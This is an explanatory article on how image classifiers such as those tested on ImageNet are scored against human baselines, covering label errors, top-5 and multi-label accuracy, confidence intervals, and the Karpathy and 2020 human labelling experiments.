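# Classifiers near human accuracy and what their remaining errors reveal

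## Classifiers, test sets and error rates

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts emails into two classes, a medical classifier may sort chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia, and an image classifier may sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Developers rarely write the rules for this by hand. They collect many examples, each with a label giving its correct category, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. On a number of standard tests, the best of these models now make about as few mistakes as people do. They still get a few percent of the test items wrong, and researchers disagree about what these errors mean.

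The usual measure is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The error rate is the remainder, so a model with 97% accuracy has an error rate of 3%. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the label, so a right answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

A model's accuracy on the examples it learned from is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data, because it may have memorised those examples. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the standard remedy, the holdout method. The developer splits the labelled data at random into a training set and a test set, often two thirds to one third, fits the model to the training set, and then compares its predictions on the test set with that set's labels. The test set stands in for data the model will be used on later, but it does this properly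 only if both sets come from the same source and the developer uses the test set once.

In practice, hardly anyone keeps to the second condition. For years, researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed for the best score, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes as a mistake that somehow worked. A public test used this way is called a benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine learning researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

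### Building ImageNet

Much of the evidence about remaining errors comes from one benchmark, ImageNet. The name originally referred to a collection of some 14 million photographs, but in most research it means the subset that the organisers of a yearly contest fixed in 2012. This subset has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation set, whose labels are public.

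Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they and others built ImageNet. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. For each class they searched several image search engines for its synonyms, sometimes adding a broader term ("whippet", "whippet dog", "whippet greyhound"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each image therefore came with a proposed label, the class they were searching for when they found it.

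Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays users for small tasks, then checked the candidate images. They saw the definition of one class and a set of candidates, and picked out the images that contained an object of that class. Several workers voted on each image, and it entered the dataset if a convincing majority accepted it. The required number of votes varied because it takes more people to reliably identify a Burmese cat than to identify a cat of any breed.

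The workers who labelled ImageNet confirmed or rejected one proposed label for an image instead of choosing among the classes, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They did not know what the other 999 classes were, and they were instructed to ignore anything else in the picture. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who is shown the wrong terrier for a breed she doesn't know has little reason to reject it. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five annotation errors, a precision of 99.7%. That is a good score for the question the workers answered, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

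Each image has only one label, even though many photographs show several things, because recording every class in every image would have taken much more work. Someone would have to answer a separate question for each class in each image. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that a smaller companion task with 200 classes and 60,000 images would require 12 million questions, or 80 times the effort of confirming a single label on each of 150,000 images. With 1,000 classes, the same 150,000 images would need 150 million answers. There are ways to reduce the work (keyboards, mice and monitors tend to appear together, and a "no" to "is there an animal?" rules out every animal class), but the organisers used them only for the smaller task.

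The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect just one noisy label per item. This seems right for finding out which of two models is better, since label noise then matters less than having many items, but it doesn't help explain what a particular error means.

### Three ways to score one photograph

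One photograph in the validation set has the official label "computer mouse", but Volkov and colleagues found eight ImageNet classes in it: a desk, a computer keyboard, the keyboard's space bar, a mouse, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt.

Suppose a classifier's five best guesses for this photograph are, in order, keyboard, desk, mouse, monitor and printer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items for which the first guess matches the official label, and by this measure the classifier is wrong. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the official label is among the five best guesses, so by this measure it is right. Multi-label accuracy is the share for which the first guess is any of the labels judged correct for the item. "Keyboard" is one of them, so the classifier is right again. The last two measures can also give different results, as with the other two invented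 sets of guesses below.

| Five guesses, best first | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard, desk, mouse, monitor, printer | wrong | right | right |
| monitor, printer, mouse, keyboard, desk | wrong | right | wrong |
| keyboard, desk, space bar, monitor, printer | wrong | wrong | right |

The contest organisers chose top-5 because of pictures like this one. They gave the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple labelled "strawberry", where an algorithm cannot determine which fruit to name. But top-5 also gives credit in the second row of the table, where the model's first guess is an object that Volkov and colleagues did not find in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues note that top-5 inflates scores on images with a single object, where four of the five guesses must be wrong but are not penalised. Researchers have since come to report top-1 most often.

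Measuring multi-label accuracy requires someone to list the acceptable labels for each image. When Tsipras and colleagues did this for 10,000 validation images, they found that over a fifth contained two or more objects from ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy on those images was roughly ten points lower across all the models they tested. The gap nearly vanished under multi-label scoring, so a good part of the top-1 errors on such images are cases where the model named another object that was present.

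Volkov and colleagues use a version of the measure that leaves out the 1,886 images in which they found no ImageNet class and treats duplicate names, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", as one. Their new labels changed some models' scores much more than others. GPT-5.4, a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text), went from 72.5% on the original labels to 77.6% on the new ones, or about 2,450 fewer errors. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Volkov and colleagues infer that models which depend less on training with labels are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. They also warn against comparing multi-label figures with older top-1 figures, because the multi-label measure is lenient. On the desk photograph, for example, it accepts any of eight answers.

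### Sampling error

Whichever measure is used, the result is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the test items are random draws from a much larger pool that nobody sees in full. The quantity of interest is the accuracy on that pool, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different figure.

How different follows from elementary probability. Let p be the chance that the model is right on a randomly drawn item, and let the test have n items, drawn independently. The number of right answers then has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error (roughly, how far a measured accuracy typically lies from the true one) is

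√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a classifier labels 97% of 1,000 test images correctly, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), which is about 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 points, to each side, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 95.9% to 98.1%.

A model that scores 97% on a test of 1,000 images has an error rate of 3%, with a margin of about 1.1 points. That margin is small relative to the accuracy but large relative to the error rate, which could be as low as 1.9% or more than twice that, at 4.1%. If a person scores 98% on a test of the same size, the margin on the difference is about 1.4 points, assuming the two scores are independent, so the person's lead could be luck. When both have taken the same test, Miller recommends comparing their results item by item, which narrows the margin if they tend to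 find the same items hard.

Quadrupling the size of a test set only halves the margin of error. On 50,000 images, the margin around an accuracy of 97% is 0.15 percentage points.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but they often come in groups, such as several questions about one text or several scans of one patient. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was about three times what the formula gave. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

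The standard error formula fails at 100% accuracy. With p = 1 it gives zero, which would mean that a model that made no mistakes on 20 images could never make one. If the true error rate is e, the chance of classifying n independent items without an error is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, given no observed errors, is the value of e for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e.

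Zero errors on 1,000 images is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 2,995 items without an error, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for software that reads amounts and account details. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which credits the 3/n rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, does the reverse calculation for safety tests of language models, where an "error" is a harmful output. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every thousand would still get through a test of 313 prompts without a harmful output 73% of the time.

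### Fifteen hundred errors

A classifier with 97% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images misclassifies 1,500 of them. The sampling error is too small to matter much, since another draw of the same size would typically give between 1,425 and 1,575 errors. But the accuracy figure doesn't identify which images the model gets wrong. The errors could be spread evenly, with one or two in each class, or they could be all 50 images in each of 30 classes, in which case the model would fail completely on those classes and make no errors on the other 970. A second model with 97% accuracy could fail on the same 1,500 images or on none of them.

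An error rate also does not show why the errors occurred. Top-1 scoring adds one error when a model answers "keyboard" for the desk photograph, when it answers "suspension bridge" for a photograph labeled "pier", and when it answers "monitor" for a photograph without one. Yet Volkov and colleagues looked at the photograph labeled "pier" and found a suspension bridge and no pier. Collecting the failures in one benchmark does not separate their causes either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images picked because models fail on them, and found that 36% carry a wrong label by its lower estimate, which leaves most of the failures to be explained in some other way. A larger test set would not identify the causes, because it reduces sampling error but does not correct the labels.

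Researchers interpret the remaining errors in three ways. Some attribute most of them to faults in the test, where the official label is wrong or leaves out an answer that a careful person would accept. Others take them as evidence that the model has learned features that predict the label on the test set but do not define the category. Still others consider them ordinary errors that more data and larger models will eliminate.

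## How human accuracy is measured

To find out whether a classifier is as accurate as people, researchers must give people the same test. A human baseline is the accuracy of a specified group of people on that test, reported with their training and working conditions. ImageNet did not come with one because the workers who labelled it never had to choose among a thousand classes.

### One annotator against GoogLeNet

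The human baseline that researchers quoted for years dates from 2014, when GoogLeNet, a neural network built at Google, had just won the yearly ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that organised the contest, wanted to know what people would score. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes how he built a web page that showed a test image next to the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each class. The annotator had to click on five classes. He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, then undergraduates, and then held a labelling session with colleagues who already knew the dataset, but they found the task too hard. Even when he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, people kept overlooking the right one, and their error rates ran as high as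 13 to 15%. He eventually trained himself and did most of the labelling alone.

Russakovsky and colleagues report results for two annotators. Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. A second annotator practised on 100 images and labelled 258. Because GoogLeNet classified the same images, Russakovsky and colleagues could sort every image into one of four cells:

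| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, GoogLeNet right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Person right, GoogLeNet wrong | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong, GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Person wrong, GoogLeNet wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 102. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the two error rates as if they came from separate samples and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022 (the chance of a lead at least this large if the two were equally accurate), or about 0.045 counting a lead in either direction. A paired test suits these data better because both labeled the same images. McNemar's test uses only the 118 images that one got right and the other got wrong. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If each were equally likely to be right on any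 of these images, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, counting both directions. Karpathy's lead was therefore probably real, but the second annotator did worse than GoogLeNet, making 31 errors on a set of images where GoogLeNet made 15.

GoogLeNet and Karpathy also made different kinds of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 22 of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of Karpathy's, to small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand. Another 13 of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs with colour or contrast filters, and about six were on abstract depictions such as drawings, statues and plush toys. Karpathy's largest group, 28 errors, came from confusing similar animals, mostly dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds, where GoogLeNet made only seven. He made 18 more because he had forgotten, or never noticed, that the right class was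 on the list. Another four came from having too few examples of a class. If all 13 photographs of a kelpie show a black dog, for instance, an annotator may reject a brown one. Pictures of many objects led to 24 errors for GoogLeNet and 12 for Karpathy, and wrong official labels accounted for about five each.

About two thirds of Karpathy's errors, then, had to do with how well he knew the classes and little to do with how well he could see.

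The two annotators both labeled 204 images. Both were right on 174 of them, Karpathy alone on 19, the second annotator alone on six, and neither on five. Russakovsky and colleagues count an image as correct if at least one annotator got it right, which gives an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A real pair would not do quite that well, because they would not always know which of them was right. The two annotators also had up to ten guesses between them, while GoogLeNet had five. Still, they rarely missed the same image, which suggests that several annotators working together would beat any one of them.

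### The 2015 claim

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set and called it the first published result to surpass human-level performance on this task. The human level was Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%.

Sampling error alone makes the comparison inconclusive. The 4.94% error rate comes from 100,000 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points. Karpathy's comes from 1,500, so its margin is about 1.1 points, and his long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4.0% and 6.2%. On 1,500 images, a 4.94% error rate would mean about 74 errors, and Karpathy made 76. The comparison is also between one person and six networks, whose outputs He and colleagues combined to reach 4.94%. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation set.

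Despite its title, *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, by He and colleagues, states that its result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general. It adds that programs still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The paper's networks made no top-5 errors in 113 classes but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

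In a note he added to his post that same month, Karpathy objected to treating his score as the human level: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise lower the error rate. His 5.1% was one point on the curve, and the error rates of his less patient labmates, which ran as high as 15%, were elsewhere on it. Based on which of his mistakes seemed fixable, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit, though nobody had measured this.

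People kept using the single number anyway. Karpathy mentions on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". Korzekwa later wrote, on a page for the research project AI Impacts, that image classifiers went from "beginner" to "superhuman" in the three years from 2012 to 2015. Setting the top of the human range at the hypothetical 3% error would make the second date later.

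### Five trained labellers

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues published a much more thorough measurement, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They spent a year on it and scored both people and models by multi-label accuracy.

This required Shankar and colleagues to make a new answer key. Three of them reviewed 40,683 images, about half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues had collected in 2019 by closely following the original procedure. The team took the top prediction of each of 72 published models for every image and judged each of the 182,597 distinct predictions correct or incorrect.

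Five people, whom the paper calls A to E, then trained for the test on other validation images. They practised on one family of animals at a time, such as terriers or monkeys, with immediate feedback, and discussed the hard distinctions as a group. They wrote a 400-page labelling guide with detailed entries for 431 classes, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the most difficult breeds. Over four weeks, starting in December 2019, each person labelled the same 2,000 images, 1,000 from each test set, in shuffled order. They could look at the guide and at 100 training images per class, compared with 13 for Karpathy. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours for the whole task.

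The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns cover only the 590 classes of inanimate objects. ResNet-50 is a standard older network, and AdvProp is a stronger one. FixRes, the best model in the study, was trained on a billion Instagram images before ImageNet.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
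| ResNet-50 | 84.2 [81.8, 86.4] | 75.7 [73.2, 78.7] | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 [91.9, 95.0] | 88.3 [86.5, 90.6] | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 [94.0, 96.7] | 89.6 [87.9, 91.8] | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 [90.0, 93.5] | 91.1 [89.6, 93.2] | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 [93.1, 96.0] | 93.9 [92.6, 95.6] | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 [94.9, 97.3] | 96.7 [95.9, 98.1] | 99.1 | 99.8 |
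| Person D | 95.7 [94.3, 96.9] | 94.8 [93.7, 96.4] | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 [96.0, 98.2] | 96.5 [95.6, 97.9] | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original test set, the intervals support only part of the ranking. They show that FixRes was more accurate than A and that all five people were more accurate than ResNet-50, but the intervals of B, C, D and E overlap with that of FixRes. Overlap does not prove that two scores are equal. Because everyone labelled the same images, Shankar and colleagues could also run McNemar's test, which puts E ahead of FixRes with a p-value of 0.037. This is weak evidence, because E was the best of five people and FixRes the best of 72 models, and the test does not account for choosing the pair after seeing the scores. The best people and the best model of 2020 seem to have been about level. According to Shankar and colleagues, the networks of early 2015, when the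 claims of superhuman accuracy began, were three to nine points worse than their five labellers.

Although overall accuracy was nearly tied, all five people scored higher than FixRes on objects. Labeller A's two-point lead on the original set is within sampling error, since only about 590 of the images show objects, but the other leads are larger than sampling error. The best labeller was ahead by about four points on ImageNet and eleven on ImageNetV2. The remaining 410 classes are animals, on which FixRes did better in the original set. Subtracting the object images from the totals gives FixRes an accuracy of about 96% on animals, and the five people between 85% and 95%. All five people mislabelled ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models mislabelled, 19 showed objects. The extent to which people and models fail on the same items beyond chance is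 called error consistency and needs a separate measure. Accuracy on the whole test depends heavily on its share of dogs, which is unusually high in ImageNet, where 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

The difference between the two test sets is clearer. Each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other, and C did slightly better on the new one, while the models lost between five and eight points. The two intervals overlap for each of the five people but for none of the three models in the table. By the formula for sampling error, FixRes lost 5.9 points with a margin of about 2.3, and B lost 0.8 with a margin of about 2.0. A small human loss is therefore possible (on objects alone, E lost 1.8 points), but a loss as large as the models' is not. Whatever makes the new images harder for models hardly affects people who have learned the classes. On ImageNetV2, B, C,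 D and E were all clearly more accurate than the best model, and only A's interval overlaps with that model's.

This experiment also has weaknesses. All five labellers were co-authors of the paper, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time. A, B and C had seen all the test images while making the answer key, and took a six-month break to forget them. The results suggest that the break worked, or at least that memory wasn't decisive, because E, who like D had never seen the images, scored highest on the original set.

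The answer key could also be biased, because the people who took the test helped decide which answers were correct. At first the key contained only answers that some model had given, so a person who correctly named an object that no model had named would have been marked wrong. After the test, the labellers therefore reviewed the human answers too and added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images. They could not look up their own answers, and they mixed in random model predictions to disguise them. But they relied on a guide they had written themselves, and if it was wrong about a breed, their answers and the key could be wrong in the same way. Such a bias could account for a point or so in the comparison with FixRes. It is a poor explanation for the gap between the two test sets, because the same people reviewed both by the same rules.

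Models have improved since. The best ones later passed 97% on multi-label versions of the ImageNet test, about the accuracy of labeller E.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both experiments raise the question of what a human score measures. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that a difference in performance between people and machines is evidence of a difference in competence only if the conditions don't explain it. Experimenters should therefore, he argues, put similar limits on both, either by giving people the machines' limits or by giving machines the limits people have.

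Karpathy overlooked the right class on 18 images. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the label is usually clearly correct once somebody points it out. He could recognise the object but got the image wrong because he couldn't keep a thousand class names in mind. A network cannot forget a class like this because it computes a score for every class on every image. Some of a model's errors may also have causes other than poor recognition. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, trained their networks on squares of 224 by 224 pixels cut from resized photographs, and a thin object may be barely visible at that size. This could explain some of GoogLeNet's 22 errors on small and thin objects, but the 2014 experiment did not test it.

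Measured human accuracy depends heavily on who does the labelling. The five labellers of 2020 had the same training and the same guide, yet their accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. The intervals of A and E are far apart, so the difference between them was not due to chance. The spread among the five was larger than the difference between FixRes and any one of them. With only one labeller, researchers could have concluded that the best model was three and a half points better than people or nearly two points worse. None of the five began as an expert on animals, and a panel of dog judges would presumably have done better on the terriers.

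Training is harder to equalise. The second annotator of 2014 had a fifth of Karpathy's practice and more than twice his error rate, and nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class. With only one person at each level of practice, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from training rather than the individual. It is also unclear what equal training would be. Karpathy practised on 500 labelled images, whereas the networks learned from 1.2 million. But he had also spent a lifetime looking at dogs and furniture, while the networks of 2015 started with no prior training. Shankar and colleagues expect that longer training would raise human accuracy above the figures they report.

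Viewing time also affects the result. A network spends the same amount of computation on every image, while the five labellers took between a couple of seconds and 40 minutes. On the three quarters of the images that they typically labelled within a minute, they were 97.5% to 99.7% correct, ignoring small differences between the test sets. FixRes also did better on these images, scoring 96.2% on the original set and 92.3% on ImageNetV2. The labellers knew when an image was difficult and spent longer on it, so a limit of a few seconds would remove that advantage.

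The answer format can raise or lower the scores of both people and models. With five guesses, anyone who sees a turtle can name all five turtle classes in ImageNet and be certain of a point without being able to tell them apart, as Shankar and colleagues note. A model produces five guesses automatically, but a person has to remember that there are five turtle classes or find them in the list. The number of classes also matters, because a person can overlook classes in a long list but not in a list of ten. Some years before the ImageNet experiment, Karpathy tested himself on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. He got 94% after much less work, when the best program got 77%.

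Hardly any accuracy figure takes the labellers' motivation into account. A worker who is paid by the image has a reason to hurry. Karpathy admits that he enjoyed only the first 200 images or so. The labellers of 2020 worked for 36 hours on a paper with their names on it, which is a strong incentive to label carefully, though they also had an interest in how the comparison came out.

The choice of test images can favour humans or models, even in careful experiments. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, re-examined a finding about very small crops of photographs. When a crop is just large enough for people to recognise the object, making it slightly smaller causes their accuracy to collapse. Earlier work had found no such collapse in models, but it used crops at the limit of human recognition. Funke and colleagues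 searched for crops at the limit of a model's recognition and found a similar collapse, so the original difference came from how the images were selected. The first version of the 2020 answer key had a related flaw, because all its proposed answers came from models.

### Comparing people as they are

One can argue that the best accuracy humans can reach matters little when deciding whether to use a classifier. A hospital considering a program to read some of its scans needs to know how many errors its own radiologists make at their usual pace, with their usual interruptions, at the end of a shift. It does not offer readings by rested specialists with unlimited time, so their accuracy is the wrong baseline. For the same reason, it should test the program on its own scans and equipment. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the radiologists under these conditions, it doesn't matter to patients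 that the radiologists could have done better under others.

This seems right, and it simplifies some comparisons. In a choice between two ways of doing a job, performance is what matters, so the measurement should include the effects of fatigue and boredom. But the reply doesn't justify applying the result elsewhere. The error rate of tired radiologists in one hospital is not a fixed human level for programs to surpass, and it isn't evidence about what a program has learned. The practical case also fits ImageNet badly, because nobody has the job of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, 118 of them dogs, so there are no workers whose usual performance could be measured.

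Competence is the more useful notion for interpreting the errors that remain near human accuracy. If careful, well-informed people disagree about an image, there may be a problem with the image or its label. But when someone gets an image wrong because they forgot that "space bar" was an option, their mistake isn't evidence of such a problem, so a model's mistake on the same image still needs an explanation.

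### Human baselines in 2026

Many human baselines are described too poorly for readers to tell which of these comparisons they support. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for recent general-purpose models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable claims about whether humans or models perform better. Their checklist covers every stage of a study, from design and recruitment to analysis and reporting.

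*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the test conditions, the resources available to participants, and any differences between the human and model tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgement. These substitutes can be useful, but an expert's estimate only predicts how people would do, and an earlier model's score doesn't measure human performance.

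*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with that standard and found that developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general scheme for documenting AI tests, asks evaluators to pilot a test and calibrate its baselines before running it, and to report safeguards for human participants where relevant. Depending on the test, a "baseline" in a 2026 report may therefore be the measured score of a described group of people, an expert's estimate, or an older model's score. Only the first is a human baseline of the kind measured in the 2014 and 2020 experiments.

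## The view that most remaining errors are faults of the test

If enough of a test's labels are wrong, a model could do as well as any careful person and still appear to fail on several percent of the images. Supporters of this view can accept that models make some real mistakes. They only have to show that wrong labels now account for more of the errors than poor recognition does.

ImageNet provides plenty of evidence for this view. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation photographs that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set under a different official label. A model that had memorised the training copy would be marked wrong for repeating its label. Most of these photographs either belong to a class that is hard to tell from another, such as a dog breed, or show several things. Often both labels are defensible. They could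 check 331 of the training labels against a list of acceptable answers, and 219 were acceptable.

### Relabelling the validation set

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed the labels for the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They used image models to propose labels, choosing six models whose proposals covered nearly all the labels five experts had given a sample of images. They kept the official label where the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five crowd workers reviewed each one with up to eight candidate labels at once, so they could compare "quill" with "feather boa" instead of judging "quill" alone. After this process, 3,163 images had no label.

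Beyer and colleagues also scored the official labels as if they were a model's answers, and the labels got 90.02%. Noisy Student and BiT-L did slightly better, with 90.55% and 90.54%. BiT-L may have benefited from being one of the six models that proposed labels, but Noisy Student was not among them. So by 2020, at least one model predicted what people would say about a picture slightly better than the official label did.

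A year later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used datasets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and Mechanical Turk workers checked them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the audit found over 5.8% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set to be wrong.

The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, released in August 2026, in which Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong. Seven annotators they had trained worked through groups of related classes. For each class, the annotators looked at the images, wrote a working definition, and then drew a box around every object that stood out. In 4,150 images, the officially labelled object is absent but another ImageNet class is present. The other wrong labels are on the 1,886 images (3.8%) that contain no ImageNet class.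 More than one label is valid for 33.3% of the images.

Earlier relabellings had put the share of images with several labels between 11% and 22%. Some of the increase comes from annotators looking more closely. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but gave up on this when they began finding objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. There may be no correct share, because it depends on how small an object can be and still count.

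The 12% is uncertain too. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, by Haolin Guo, compares ReImageNet with the 2020 labels and finds that they agree on whether the official label is right for only 86% of images. Both mark the official label as wrong on 3,008 images, about 6% of the set, which is close to the 2021 estimate. ReImageNet alone marks it as wrong on 2,402 images, and the 2020 labels alone on 4,448. A cautious estimate of the share of wrong labels is therefore 6%, though 12% is plausible. Trained annotators also make mistakes. In an earlier case study by members of the same group, annotators rechecked difficult images where the multimodal model GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time.

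### Which models gain

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The table shows the percent accuracy of seven of these models. The last two columns combine their results for images with one label and images with several.

| | Official labels | New labels | Gain | Official label right (43,964 images) | Official label wrong (4,150 images) |
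|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 80.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.1 | 80.1 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 5.4 | 77.7 | 44.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 2.3 | 93.6 | 40.1 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 1.2 | 92.8 | 33.9 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 1.2 | 93.3 | 34.1 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 96.8 | 33.6 |

GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal models. A separate text encoder matched their answers to the nearest class name. SigLIP2-g learned from images paired with text. The other three models, including DINOv3, depend on ImageNet's own training labels. DINOv3 uses them by looking up the labelled training images most similar to the new one.

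The multimodal models gained five to six points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. The multimodal models had more errors to correct, but that can explain only part of the difference. The new labels removed about 19% of GPT-5.4's errors and less than 1% of EVA-02's. SigLIP2-g also gained about twice as much as DINOv3 and EffNetV2, although all three started within a point of one another.

Volkov and colleagues attribute this pattern to training with labels. When a picture shows a desk with a mouse and a keyboard, a multimodal model has no basis for choosing the object that the official label names. A supervised model was trained on 1.28 million examples of how ImageNet labels pictures.

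### Did supervised models learn the labelling habits?

The new labels changed thousands of EVA-02's results, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, so its score rose by only 0.05 points.

The official label is right on 43,964 of the 48,114 images (91.4%), according to the new labels. A model that never named an object that wasn't in the image could match the official labels on at most 91.4% of images, and only if it guessed correctly which object the label names in every image with several. EVA-02 scored 91.3% even though it named absent objects on 3.2% of the correctly labelled images, so some of its matches must have been with wrong labels.

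The table also gives a minimum for how often EVA-02 matched a wrong label. It matched the official label on about 43,942 images. Among the correctly labelled images, it named a valid class on 42,570, so it matched the official label on at most that many. At least 1,372 matches must therefore be on the 4,150 wrongly labelled images, about a third of them. On another 1,396 of the wrongly labelled images, EVA-02 named a class that is present. The correction therefore added 1,396 images to the model's correct total and removed at least 1,372 others.

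Guo found a similar result on 4,767 images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models fail on. When any class present in the image counted as correct, and no other class did, 26% of the best classifier's errors became correct answers and 13% of its correct answers became errors. Its accuracy rose by one point.

A model can repeat a wrong label without having learned a habit peculiar to ImageNet. One validation photograph is officially labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, so a model could confuse them for the same reason people do.

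Photographs with several objects make a better test. Beyer and colleagues took images whose official label was one of several acceptable answers, and calculated how often a model would match that label by choosing among those answers at random. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so random choice would match the label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. This doesn't settle the question, because the model and the label might both usually name the most prominent object.

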